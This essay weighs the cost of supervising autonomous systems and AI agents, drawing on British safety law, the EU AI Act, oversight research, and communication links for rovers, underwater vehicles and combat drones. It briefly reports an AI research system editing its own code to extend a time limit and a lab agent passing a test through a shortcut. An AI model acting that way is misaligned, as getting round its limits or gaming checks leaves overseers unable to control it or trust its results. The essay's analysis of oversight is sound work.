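British safety law lets an employer leave out a precaution because of its cost, but makes it hard to prove that the cost justifies doing so. The leading case concerned a miner, Mr Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. His widow took the National Coal Board to court. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

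Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's 2017 case note on *Edwards v National Coal Board*. In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith said that this term is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

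In *Mineral Park*, the court compared the cost of digging with the usual cost of digging. The test in *Edwards* compares the cost of a precaution with the danger to a person, so it is a much better model for supervision. Under that test, an owner can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the danger, not just slightly greater. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI agent to direct its forklifts at night. Watching the agent would cost £300 a night and avert injuries that an assessor values at £100. If the warehouse only had to weigh costs against benefits, it could save the money. Under *Edwards*, it must pay for the watcher unless a ratio of three to one is grossly disproportionate.

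Nobody has fixed the ratio at which that happens. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors that the greater the risk, the higher the ratio may go before it becomes gross. HSE bases this on a remark by another of the judges, Lord Justice Tucker, and concedes that no authoritative case settles it. The trade magazine SHP has objected that HSE relies heavily on a personal-injury claim from before the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, under which the regulator now works.

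HSE's guidance covers danger to health, safety and welfare, so it would apply to an agent that moves forklifts but not to one that writes a browser. Several of its rules nevertheless transfer easily to arguments about agents. Lost productivity counts as part of the sacrifice a precaution requires, so the operator may include the time agents spend waiting for approval. The operator's ability to afford a precaution does not count, so a start-up cannot plead lack of money. Inspectors will not accept a cheaper option that protects people less if the better one is available at reasonable cost. A practice is not necessarily good just because the whole industry follows it.

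Another rule applies to the claim that there are too many machines to watch. Where a precaution would cost too much across a whole system, HSE expects the employer to consider it place by place, because it may still be reasonable where the danger is high or the cost low. A company that cannot afford to have people approve all of an agent's actions may well be able to afford approval of its payments and deletions.

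The European Union's AI Act also uses the language of proportion. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This opening requirement has no exception for cost. Proportion applies to the oversight measures, which must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build them into the system "when technically feasible" or else identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

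The people overseeing the system must be able to understand it, override it and halt it in a safe state, "as appropriate and proportionate". Unlike *Edwards*, this wording does not specify how far a safeguard's burden must outweigh its benefit before it can be omitted. The article sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so expense and inconvenience can still justify dropping it.

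Checking compliance with human oversight requirements also costs money. Tests could range from a simple checklist to resource-intensive experiments on whether the oversight works, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). A provider that has already cut spending on supervision can save more by choosing the checklist.

The Act leaves a larger gap between design and use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that providers must design for oversight and specify the measures, but deployers have no clear duty to put those measures in place. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the instructions and suspend it when risks arise. Many AI agents will not fall into the high-risk class, and lawmakers have postponed the duties for those that do until December 2027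 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues also write that even where effective oversight is possible, it can be expensive and can undermine an agent's "core value proposition", its ability to work autonomously. They add this "for completeness" and do not offer it as a defence of unsupervised agents, though someone else could easily use it as one.

That defence is sound for lost time, but it becomes circular if the seller defines the product as unsupervised and then complains that supervision spoils it. HSE has met a similar argument. It accepts that a regulator should not forbid a design without which "the very essence or ethos of the business" would disappear, but says such situations are rare because there are usually several ways to run the same business. Most people who buy a coding agent want working software, and they might not mind getting it two days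 later.

### Who pays when the operator saves

All these tests need someone to compare a saving with a risk, and the comparison is fairest when both fall on the same party. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let its Claude model run a small vending business, first in its own offices and later at The Wall Street Journal. At the newspaper, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Having a person approve each order would have prevented most of this but taken some time. The people who went without an approver had chosen to run the experiment, and the losses were small, so they were entitled to decide that approval wasn't worth the time.

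The Coal Board saved the cost of the shoring, while Mr Edwards bore the risk of the roof falling. An operator in that position has an incentive to call a precaution too expensive, or perhaps impossible, since "impossible" sounds better and ends the discussion sooner. This is a good reason to make the operator prove the claim, as the 1911 Act did. For an unwatched agent that handles strangers' money or medical records, the proof would have to count the strangers' losses as well as the reviewers' wages.

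HSE gives an example of how such losses can be overlooked. A factory installs a fan that clears fumes from the workshop by blowing them outside, where the public breathes them. HSE subtracts the harm to the public from the benefit to the workers. A company that cuts spending on reviewers and leaves its customers to discover the mistakes similarly shifts harm onto others, but its own accounts will record only the saving.

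## The view that live supervision is the wrong thing to ask for

Proponents of the two views above disagree about whether live supervision is possible and what it costs, but they all assume it is worth having. Some writers doubt this, describing supervisors who have a working link, enough time and a salary but still cannot tell whether the machine is doing the right thing. If such supervisors are common, it is too early to ask what supervision costs, because the money may buy very little.

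These writers differ about the remedy. Some would have people set limits or approve a plan before the machine acts, and review what it did afterwards. Others would keep the live supervisor but change the conditions under which the supervisor works.

### Supervisors who are present and miss the error

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh had argued the year before that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, so they are not looking for a reason to drop human supervision. The 2026 paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on, so the operator is badly prepared to take over when the machine fails.

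People pay less attention when a system rarely needs their help. Mitchell and colleagues cite Mary Cummings's research on boredom and distraction in people who supervise several unmanned vehicles, which is a reason to be cautious about saving money by assigning more systems to each supervisor. Coding agents can cause the opposite problem by asking for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve.

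People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, and they agree with it more often if they see it before forming their own view. Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu studied experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of a program).

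A 2025 observational study at several centres reported signs that endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lose skill after working with AI. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model.

These findings vary in how much they show about supervisors. The essay writers were not supervising anything, and the clinic study was observational, so it cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other changes in the clinics. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. Their review makes it likely that supervisors get worse, but they do not say how large any of the effects is. The size matters a great deal, because a supervisor is still well worth paying if they miss one error in ten, but probably not if they miss nine.

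Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that weak supervision could make the agent itself worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, including approvals. If a tired supervisor approves an explanation because it reads well, the next version of the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They offer this as a possible feedback loop, not one that anyone has observed.

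Even an alert supervisor may have too little usable information about what the system is doing. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to step in on time. Makers of agents mostly supply ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done. Without that account, a supervisor may not know when to pause the agent.

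Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a 7,230-word log. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read it.

In a subtler case from the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speeds of each fly and then average across the flies. The agent used a single fly instead. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps. An alert supervisor who approved only the final figures would have missed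 it too.

### The operator who learns to agree

Military and maritime writers worry about supervisors whose approval has become a formality. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues describe two ways this happens. An operator may rubber-stamp decisions for lack of expertise or time, and even an expert with plenty of time may give the machine's judgment too much weight. They conclude that putting a person back into a highly autonomous system will either limit its performance or, if the operator preserves that performance, make the control meaningless.

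For rubber-stamping, this dilemma describes costly supervision, because an operator who accepts a slower system and trains the staff can keep the control meaningful. Automation bias is harder to remove with money, because it affects even people who have the training and the time.

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, goes further and argues that the engineers who test a system can train the disagreement out of its operators. Her main example is CODE, an American military project that lets one person supervise a group of drones. In a search-and-destroy mission, the operator controls the drones at three points, by drawing a box around the area they may search, confirming each target they propose, and accepting the plan of attack. Drawing the box is approval in advance, while the other two steps are live supervision.

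Developers test such a system together with its trained operators. If the system and operators together make too many mistakes, the developers often change the screen or the training until the operators reliably give the right answer. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a correct identification whenever the target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading information from the display, and the testers then correctly agree with the machine much more often. She asks how much of the decision the operator is still making.

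This is a thought experiment about how testing works, and she does not claim that CODE's developers did this. Agreeing with the machine is not itself a fault, since in her example the machine was right. The problem arises later, when the object beside the target really is a school bus and the screen no longer shows it. We should therefore want to know how often an operator refuses when the machine is wrong, and a test cannot measure that if it includes only cases in which the machine is right.

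Davidovic doubts that there is any moral reason to put a person in the loop if a system works as well or better without one. She also sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and drawing a box and defining the targets inside it, provided that the information is equally good. She still wants to keep human judgment, which she thinks people can apply during development, testing or deployment, and she allows that in some cases the right answer is not to use AI.

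### Control without anyone watching

The debate over "meaningful human control" has produced the fullest theory of how people could control a machine they are not watching. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. Diplomats at the United Nations took it up within a year, but it still has no universally accepted definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Both come from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

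Tracking means that the machine responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it by what the machine would do if things were different. A weapon system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact only if it would report children when they were there and would not when they weren't. It must also change its behaviour when the answer changes what the commander has reason to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Its correct answers depended on the wolves standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

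Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Tracing fails if programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because no one person then meets both requirements.

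Neither condition requires anyone to be present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person in the loop may only be pushing a button by reflex when a light comes on, and that control need not be close to the action in space or time. Under their conditions, the landing of Perseverance could count as under meaningful human control, because its guidance system did what the engineers had reason to want, and the engineers understood it and were accountable for it. A coding agent might fail both conditions even though a person approves its actions, if that person is bored.

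Albrecht and colleagues use the same term but require a person to be involved in every ethically weighty decision the machine makes. For them, someone who decides only whether and when to use a system does not have meaningful control of it. The two groups want control for somewhat different purposes. Albrecht and colleagues want someone who can fairly take responsibility for each decision, which seems to call for closeness. But people can be responsible for harm through an earlier choice, as the drunk driver is, at least if they could have foreseen the harm. So closeness is not always needed even for that purpose.

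Aegis, a ship's defence system that can track and engage over 100 targets at once, shows how earlier control can work. As Davidovic describes it, the commander chooses in advance among "doctrines" that set how much Aegis may do alone against each kind of threat. Some doctrines let it act by itself and others keep a person in the loop, depending on the area and the threats expected there.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the same approach to AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If the professor approved each one, she would save no time. Instead she writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the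 values it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

Their best argument is about a mistake that live approval would probably miss however much anyone spent on it. Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students whom the professor has a duty to supervise. Someone approving the refusals one at a time would see nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only in a review of the whole week.

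### Where limits and records fail

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards improves the next run but often does nothing to repair the damage from the last one. The professor can apologise to her students and offer new dates. But Baum and colleagues also imagine the agent sending out her unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time because somebody had a plausible reason to ask. She realises only afterwards that she wanted a stricter confidentiality rule than the one she had written, and she cannot get the copies back. Learning by inspection is reasonable for an agent that manages a diary but unacceptable for one that controls a weapon, because it relies on the early mistakes being ones people can live with.

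Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulations first, and they regard live supervision as a complement that the agenda provides for under certain conditions. They also say that if nobody can make a high-risk agent's actions inspectable or its rules revisable, people should postpone using it. They hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm, in the sense of explaining and justifying rather than deserving blame, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions.

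Passi and Singh worry that such arrangements can leave a user responsible for a system that others designed badly. They borrow Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Baum and colleagues reply in part by giving the companies that build and deploy agents their own duties. A professor who buys a closed product will depend heavily on the seller to meet those duties.

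Limits set in advance have a different weakness in that somebody has to write them before the situation exists. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles over an area chosen before launch and destroys any enemy radar it finds transmitting there. Its instructions are precise about radars but don't cover people who may be standing beside one, and Davidovic mentions worries that Harpy cannot assess such harm. Her comparison between picking a target and drawing a box depends on the information being equally good in both cases, but information goes out of date. An operator who picks a target knows what is there now, while one who drew a box an hour ago has only a description from that time. That description may stay accurate all day for an empty stretch of sea but be wrong within minutes for a town.

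An agent may also get round a limit. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research, and set a maximum time for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit can substitute for a supervisor only if the agent cannot change it.

Approving a plan is a form of supervision that takes effort of its own, and more detailed limits take more effort and leave less for the agent to do. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued about how much of the method to put into an agent's instructions. With short instructions, the agent had to guess. With long ones, the scientists did much of the thinking themselves, and one of them worried that the instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with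 short instructions but used more computing with long ones.

Handing difficult cases back to a person can solve the problem of the unforeseen only if the machine detects that a case is unusual and the person is able to judge it. Detection is hard when the machine is confidently mistaken. Someone who has seen nothing of the agent's work for three hours and then gets an urgent question is poorly placed to judge it, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

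### Designing for the person who watches

Mitchell and colleagues do not think that testing an agent before it acts and reviewing its work afterwards can replace live supervision. Agents choose their own steps, so testers cannot list in advance everything that may go wrong. Reviewing only an agent's output misses many of its errors. Somebody therefore has to judge what the agent does while it runs. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating that person's needs as a design requirement as important as the agent's abilities.

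Several of their measures make the supervisor think before agreeing. The supervisor can be asked to write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or required to verify a consequential action before the agent proceeds. Others save attention. The agent can present all its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work, and software can check whatever needs no judgment. Employers can add breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks and regular periods of work without AI. They can also make sure that the person who approves the agent's work does not profit from approving it.

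Planting known errors in the agent's output answers Davidovic's question about whether the operator is still deciding. The people who oversee the operators can count how many of these errors get through, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The count measures how often operators refuse when the machine is wrong, so the quality of supervision doesn't have to be assumed. An operator who misses an error can be given a break, a different task or more training.

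These measures draw on existing research, much of it from before AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more work on designing and evaluating them. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. They also argue that better explanations alone will not solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong, can increase unwarranted trust, and needs an attentive reader.

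A case from the biology laboratory gives more reason for optimism about tools. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, wanted to check how an agent sorted the movements of a fly's leg into steps and pauses. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong. The check took one glance, but an error that shifted every label by a single video frame could leave the graph looking plausible.

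### A fourth situation or another cost

Most ways a live supervisor can fail have a known remedy, but the remedies take money or time, or make the machine less capable.

| Why the supervisor fails | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Breaks, shifts, changes of task | More staff |
| Too much trust in the machine | Own decision first, planted errors | Slower work, extra reviewers |
| Skill is lost | Regular work without AI | Staff time |
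| The record is too long or obscure | Summaries, graphs, checks by software | Engineering, and some loss of detail |
| The method is too obscure to check | A simpler method | Possibly worse results |
| Nobody knows how to tell a right action from a wrong one | None yet | Cannot be bought |

The simpler method deserves more attention than it usually gets. Ryo could accept a rule that counted the fly's leg as moving whenever its speed passed a fixed line on the graph, because he could see the line and check the result himself. A trained classifier might have used more information, such as the fly's posture, but it would have been harder for him to check. An operator who says that nobody can follow what a machine is doing has often chosen a machine that is hard to follow. That may be a good choice, but the difficulty it creates belongs under "merely costly" rather than "impossible".

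The last row of the table describes a real fourth situation, in which the link works and there is plenty of time, but no training, tool or extra reviewer known today would let anyone judge the action before it does harm. Some of the code changes that even their developers do not understand may belong here. Nobody has counted such cases, and the evidence from Mitchell and colleagues and from Passi and Singh mostly concerns failures that belong in the other rows. Inability to judge is therefore usually a form of costly supervision, with costs that include training and design as well as wages.

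A true fourth situation, in which nobody can judge an action even with time to study it, would also do little to help the defenders of fully autonomous agents. When there is no link or the loop is too slow, people can't supervise live, but they can still approve a plan and review the results. In the fourth situation, the people who write the limits and read the records would be unable to judge the action either.

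People might still judge the machine by its results over many runs. Albrecht and colleagues argue that once a self-driving car has clearly proved safe enough, it is hard to say what ethical objection remains. This approach works if mistakes are frequent enough to measure, small enough to tolerate and visible when they happen, and if the machine keeps operating in conditions like those of the trials. If any of these requirements isn't met, an operator's plea that no one could have understood the machine is a reason to confine it more tightly or leave it switched off.

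## Whether the link is absent or only not paid for

Live supervision needs a signal, so the simplest defence for leaving a machine unsupervised is that no signal could have reached it. This defence holds only if no known technology could have provided a link in time and on a scale comparable to the project's own.

Distance weakens and delays a signal but does not by itself make a link impossible, because a big enough antenna will still pick it up. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes control from the ground as "physically infeasible" because of the speed of light, in settings that range from low Earth orbit to the seas of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. The paper's own calculations suggest a smaller problem. They show that all the radio and sound links in a set of student mission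 designs would be strong enough in normal conditions, including the link from a buoy floating on Titan to an orbiter round Saturn. The round trip to Earth would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes, so a person could answer the buoy, but only slowly.

They also score how much autonomy each mission needs, from 0 to 1, as min(1, log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5), where τ is the round-trip time in seconds. A Mars landing scores 0.585 and the Titan buoys 0.796. The two satellite systems near Earth score 0.06, which by their own account means that people on the ground could in principle make every decision. The formula has no term for a link that fails. But if τ is the time until anybody hears from the machine again, Ran, the vehicle lost under the Antarctic ice with batteries for 36 hours, scores 1. Ran was harder to reach than a buoy near Saturn would be because of what blocked its signal.

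### Mars and its few relays

Mars blocks direct contact between Earth and a rover on its surface for roughly half of each Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The team therefore sends the rover a full day's commands each Martian morning. The rover carries them out alone and later sends its pictures and measurements to an orbiter overhead, which forwards them to Earth. The team studies them and writes the next day's commands while the rover waits overnight.

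Mars has few relay orbiters, and they are old. *Recommendation for the Next-Generation Mars Relay Orbiter* (Voss, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2026) lists five, three American and two European, all built mainly for science. These include MAVEN, which NASA has lost, according to *NASA faces a crucial choice on a Mars spacecraft*. NASA's best remaining relay has been at Mars for 20 years.

How long a rover can talk to an orbiter depends on the orbiter's height. One satellite can serve a fraction (1 − cos ρ) / 2 of the planet's surface, where ρ is the angle, measured at the planet's centre, between the point directly below the satellite and the edge of the area it can serve. Voss and colleagues count a rover as in view when the orbiter is at least 10 degrees above the rover's horizon. With that limit, the formula gives these figures for Mars.

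| Height of orbit | Share of the surface in view | Average contact per Martian day | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 3% | About 50 minutes, in short passes | Highest |
| 2,000 km | 13% | About 3 hours | Lower |
| 17,031 km, fixed above one spot | 33%, always the same third | Continuous in that third, none elsewhere | About a thousandth of the rate from low orbit |

An orbiter in a low orbit can also lose sight of Earth itself, for up to 40 minutes of each two-hour circuit.

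NASA's two rovers, Perseverance and Curiosity, are about 60 degrees of longitude apart and not far from the equator. A single satellite in the highest of these orbits could therefore keep both in view day and night, and Voss and colleagues note that a rover could communicate with it through the antenna it uses for Earth. They still recommend a height between 500 and 2,000 km because they prioritize data volume. Covering nearly the whole planet would take three or four satellites in the high orbit. They describe a constellation of 14 for continuous coverage of the whole planet from 2,000 km.

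NASA (2026) announced on 1 September that Blue Origin would build, launch and operate the next orbiter under a fixed-price contract worth up to about $700 million. NASA expects delivery by the end of 2028 and service at Mars by 2030. The law that funds the orbiter calls for "robust, continuous communications", according to ISS Tracker's *NASA outlines objectives for Mars communications orbiter* (2026). However, a single orbiter at the heights that Voss and colleagues recommend could not stay in continuous contact with anything on the ground. At the same price, four satellites would cost up to about $2.8 billion and fourteen would cost almost $10 billion, though later copies should cost less than the first.

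So a rover is out of contact for most of the day, but money could change that. The team still couldn't steer it in real time, since a signal would take 6 to 44 minutes to make the round trip. But they could send several short plans a day, and a rover that stopped at noon in front of doubtful sand might get an answer the same afternoon.

More orbiters would also need more time on the antennas on Earth, which are already crowded. The Deep Space Network has sites in California, Spain and Australia and supports nearly 60 missions. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (2023) found that demand at times exceeded supply by as much as 40%, and that over the previous five years missions had received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer hours than they asked for. The network has no list of priorities, so mission managers negotiate with one another for time. During the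 Artemis I flight round the Moon in late 2022, NASA gave the capsule priority, and missions including the Mars rovers sent home less data or sent it later, according to Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026).

This shortage, too, is largely a matter of spending. The network's annual budget had fallen from $250 million in 2010 to $200 million around the time of the audit, and SpaceNews reported that its managers expected further cuts. The expected cost of NASA's programme of new antennas had grown from $419 million to $706 million, and the NASA Office of Inspector General did not expect all three sites to be complete before 2029, nearly five years late. The network has so little spare capacity that one accident matters. *Deep Space Network antenna mishap blamed on poor training and procedures* (Foust, 2026) reports that the largest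 antenna in California turned too far in September 2025, tore its cables and hoses and flooded its base, and was still out of service by June 2026.

### When the Sun is in the way

The blackout at solar conjunction is a harder case. During the most recent one, NASA planned to send no commands for 18 days. Conjunctions occur about every 26 months, so the blackout takes up a little over 2% of the time.

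Some of the difficulty is distance, because Mars is then at its furthest from Earth. De Curtò and colleagues calculated that a spacecraft's radio link sending 64,000 bits a second would work at 2.25 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun but fail at 2.67 times that distance. Cutting the rate to 4,000 bits a second would restore the link with plenty to spare, since each bit would last 16 times as long and be easier to pick out from the noise. This undercuts their statement that the constraint "is not a matter of bandwidth or protocol design", at least for this link. But the calculation covers only distance, not the hot gas around the Sun, which is NASA's stated reason for pausing communication.

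A relay spacecraft stationed far to one side of the Sun could pass messages round it. This would need no new science, and NASA's contract with Blue Origin for a relay in Mars orbit gives a rough idea of the price, although a relay between the planets would be a different machine. So far nobody has bought one to cover an 18-day gap, which seems sensible. The link is absent during that time, but a parked rover is in little danger, and people can prepare because they know the date of the gap years ahead and its length to the day.

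### Under water and under ice

Salt water conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves, most of them within a few metres. Sound travels much further. It moves at about 1,500 metres a second in the sea, some 200,000 times slower than radio, but the delay hardly matters over short distances. A question and its answer take only four seconds at three kilometres, the maximum range of Ran's acoustic link.

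De Curtò and colleagues give a group of five minesweeping vehicles a round-trip time of 0.1 seconds, and so an autonomy score of almost zero. That time is wrong, or at least unclear, because it fits two vehicles 75 metres apart, whereas they assume a three-kilometre sound link for the same group. On that link the round trip takes four seconds. Even then the score is only 0.14, so a person could still supervise the vehicles as long as they stayed within range.

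The main limits are range and capacity. Acoustic modems, which turn data into sound, carry at most some tens of thousands of bits a second over a few kilometres, and often far less, because echoes from the seabed and the ice blur the signal. That is too slow for live video. Voss and colleagues give 100,000 to 500,000 bits a second as the typical rate from Mars when it is furthest from Earth, so a ship can receive data more slowly from a vehicle three kilometres below it than NASA does from Mars.

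By the standard of comparable scale, Ran's link was absent. Sound relays every three kilometres might have provided one, but a route as long as the 60 km that the British vehicle Autosub travelled under Antarctic ice would need about 20 of them. Each would have to hang in the water beneath the ice shelf, which was 200 to 500 metres thick over Ran's route, so somebody would have to drill a hole for every relay or send another vehicle to put it in place. Engineers can do these things separately, but doing them together would take a far bigger expedition than the survey being supervised. The relays would also confine Ran to the line they followed, when its purpose was to explore.

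An optical fibre is the other way to communicate with a vehicle under the ice. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts built Nereid Under Ice, a vehicle that unreels a fibre about as thin as a hair as it swims, so pilots on the ship can steer it and watch live video over distances of up to tens of kilometres. This allows live supervision at the edge of an ice shelf or beneath floating sea ice. The length of fibre on the spool limits the range, and the pilot has to keep track of the trailing fibre on every turn. Because ice or rock can cut the fibre at any moment, the vehicle still needs enough autonomy to find its own way back. The method can't support a dive like Ran's, which could run to 300 km.

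### Two answers to jamming

On the Ukrainian front, pilots steer small attack drones over a radio link, using the picture from an onboard camera, and enemy transmitters jam the signal. Jamming is usually worst near the target, and a drone that loses its link there tends to crash. Since 2024 both armies have responded by steering drones through optical fibre or by letting them finish the attack on their own.

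A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control until impact because there is no radio signal to jam. A spool and a small converter replace the radio. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the spool weighs more than a kilogram and most units fly these drones 15 to 25 km, although some are working towards 50. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 of them in 2025 and had supplied more than 92% of that number in 2026 by April.

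Fibre drones' share of all drones is less certain. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that it was no more than 15% along the whole front. In May the drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko wrote that units still used fibre but "not as much as it used to be", according to DroneXL (2026). In September Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that fibre drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. These reports may all be true, because Zhluktenko was speaking from one unit's experience and the 70% figure covers only the National Guard, which is one part of Ukraine's forces.

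Zhluktenko gave price as the reason. His unit had paid $300 for a 50 km spool and was now paying $2,500. The two armies use tens of millions of kilometres of fibre a year and compete for it with builders of AI data centres, who want the same bend-resistant type. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026) puts the fibre for a single drone with a range of 30 km at nearly $1,000. Ukraine's defence ministry has, in effect, decided to keep paying for the link, and now adjusts its contracts when the price of fibre changes so that manufacturers can keep delivering.

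Spending more cannot remove all the limits of fibre. A Chinese company offers 100 km reels in Russia for about $4,515, but Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, points out that a bigger spool can make the drone slower and clumsier and leave less room for explosives. In spring 2025 Ukrainian drones flew about 1,400 km to set fire to a fibre factory in Russia, much farther than a spool could reach. Soldiers also told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre still does not always unwind properly in flight, and one crew commander described three or four supply runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

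The second answer costs much less. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module that steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that the pilot picks the target from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone locks on and completes the attack even if it loses the link. Defence Matters reports that the module adds about 10% to the price of an 18,500-hryvnia drone, which is roughly $40.

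| | Fibre | Guidance for the last stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot can call off the attack | Until impact | Until the link fails after the lock, up to 1,000 m out |
| Range | Usually 15–25 km, sometimes 50 km | Up to 30 km, by radio until the lock |
| Extra cost per drone | Nearly $1,000 for 30 km | About $40 |
| Extra weight | More than 1 kg | A camera and a small computer |
| Typical failure | The thread breaks or sticks | Jamming before the lock, or a lock on the wrong thing |

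The company claims the module produces two to four times as many hits, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of about 80% for one drone that carries it, but nobody has published independent tests. The module protects only the end of the flight, whereas fibre protects all of it.

Supervision by fibre and supervision with the module are more alike than they look, because in both a person finds the target and commits the drone to it. At 80 km an hour, that drone's top speed, the last 1,000 metres take 45 seconds. A commander who buys the module therefore saves about $950 but may lose the chance to call off the attack in those 45 seconds, for example if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. But soldiers who choose fibre mostly do so because it gets the drone to the target, and the pilot's continuing veto comes with it. If the module proves as reliable as its makers claim, many units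 may decide they can do without the veto.

When jamming cuts a drone's radio link within fibre range, the drone therefore lacks a link because of a choice about cost, weight and performance. A unit that cannot get enough fibre spools is not to blame, and Ukrainian soldiers complain of shortages. But jamming alone does not show that a drone had to act without human supervision.

### Remote places with a view of the sky

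Drone makers have turned to satellites for control beyond the reach of fibre. Manufacturers say a Starlink terminal costs about $300, less than a third of the price of 30 km of fibre. One source in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* says, "You could even fly it from a café in Kyiv." The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russian developers began fitting the terminals to drones at scale around January 2026, which extended the drones' range and threatened Ukrainian supply lines.

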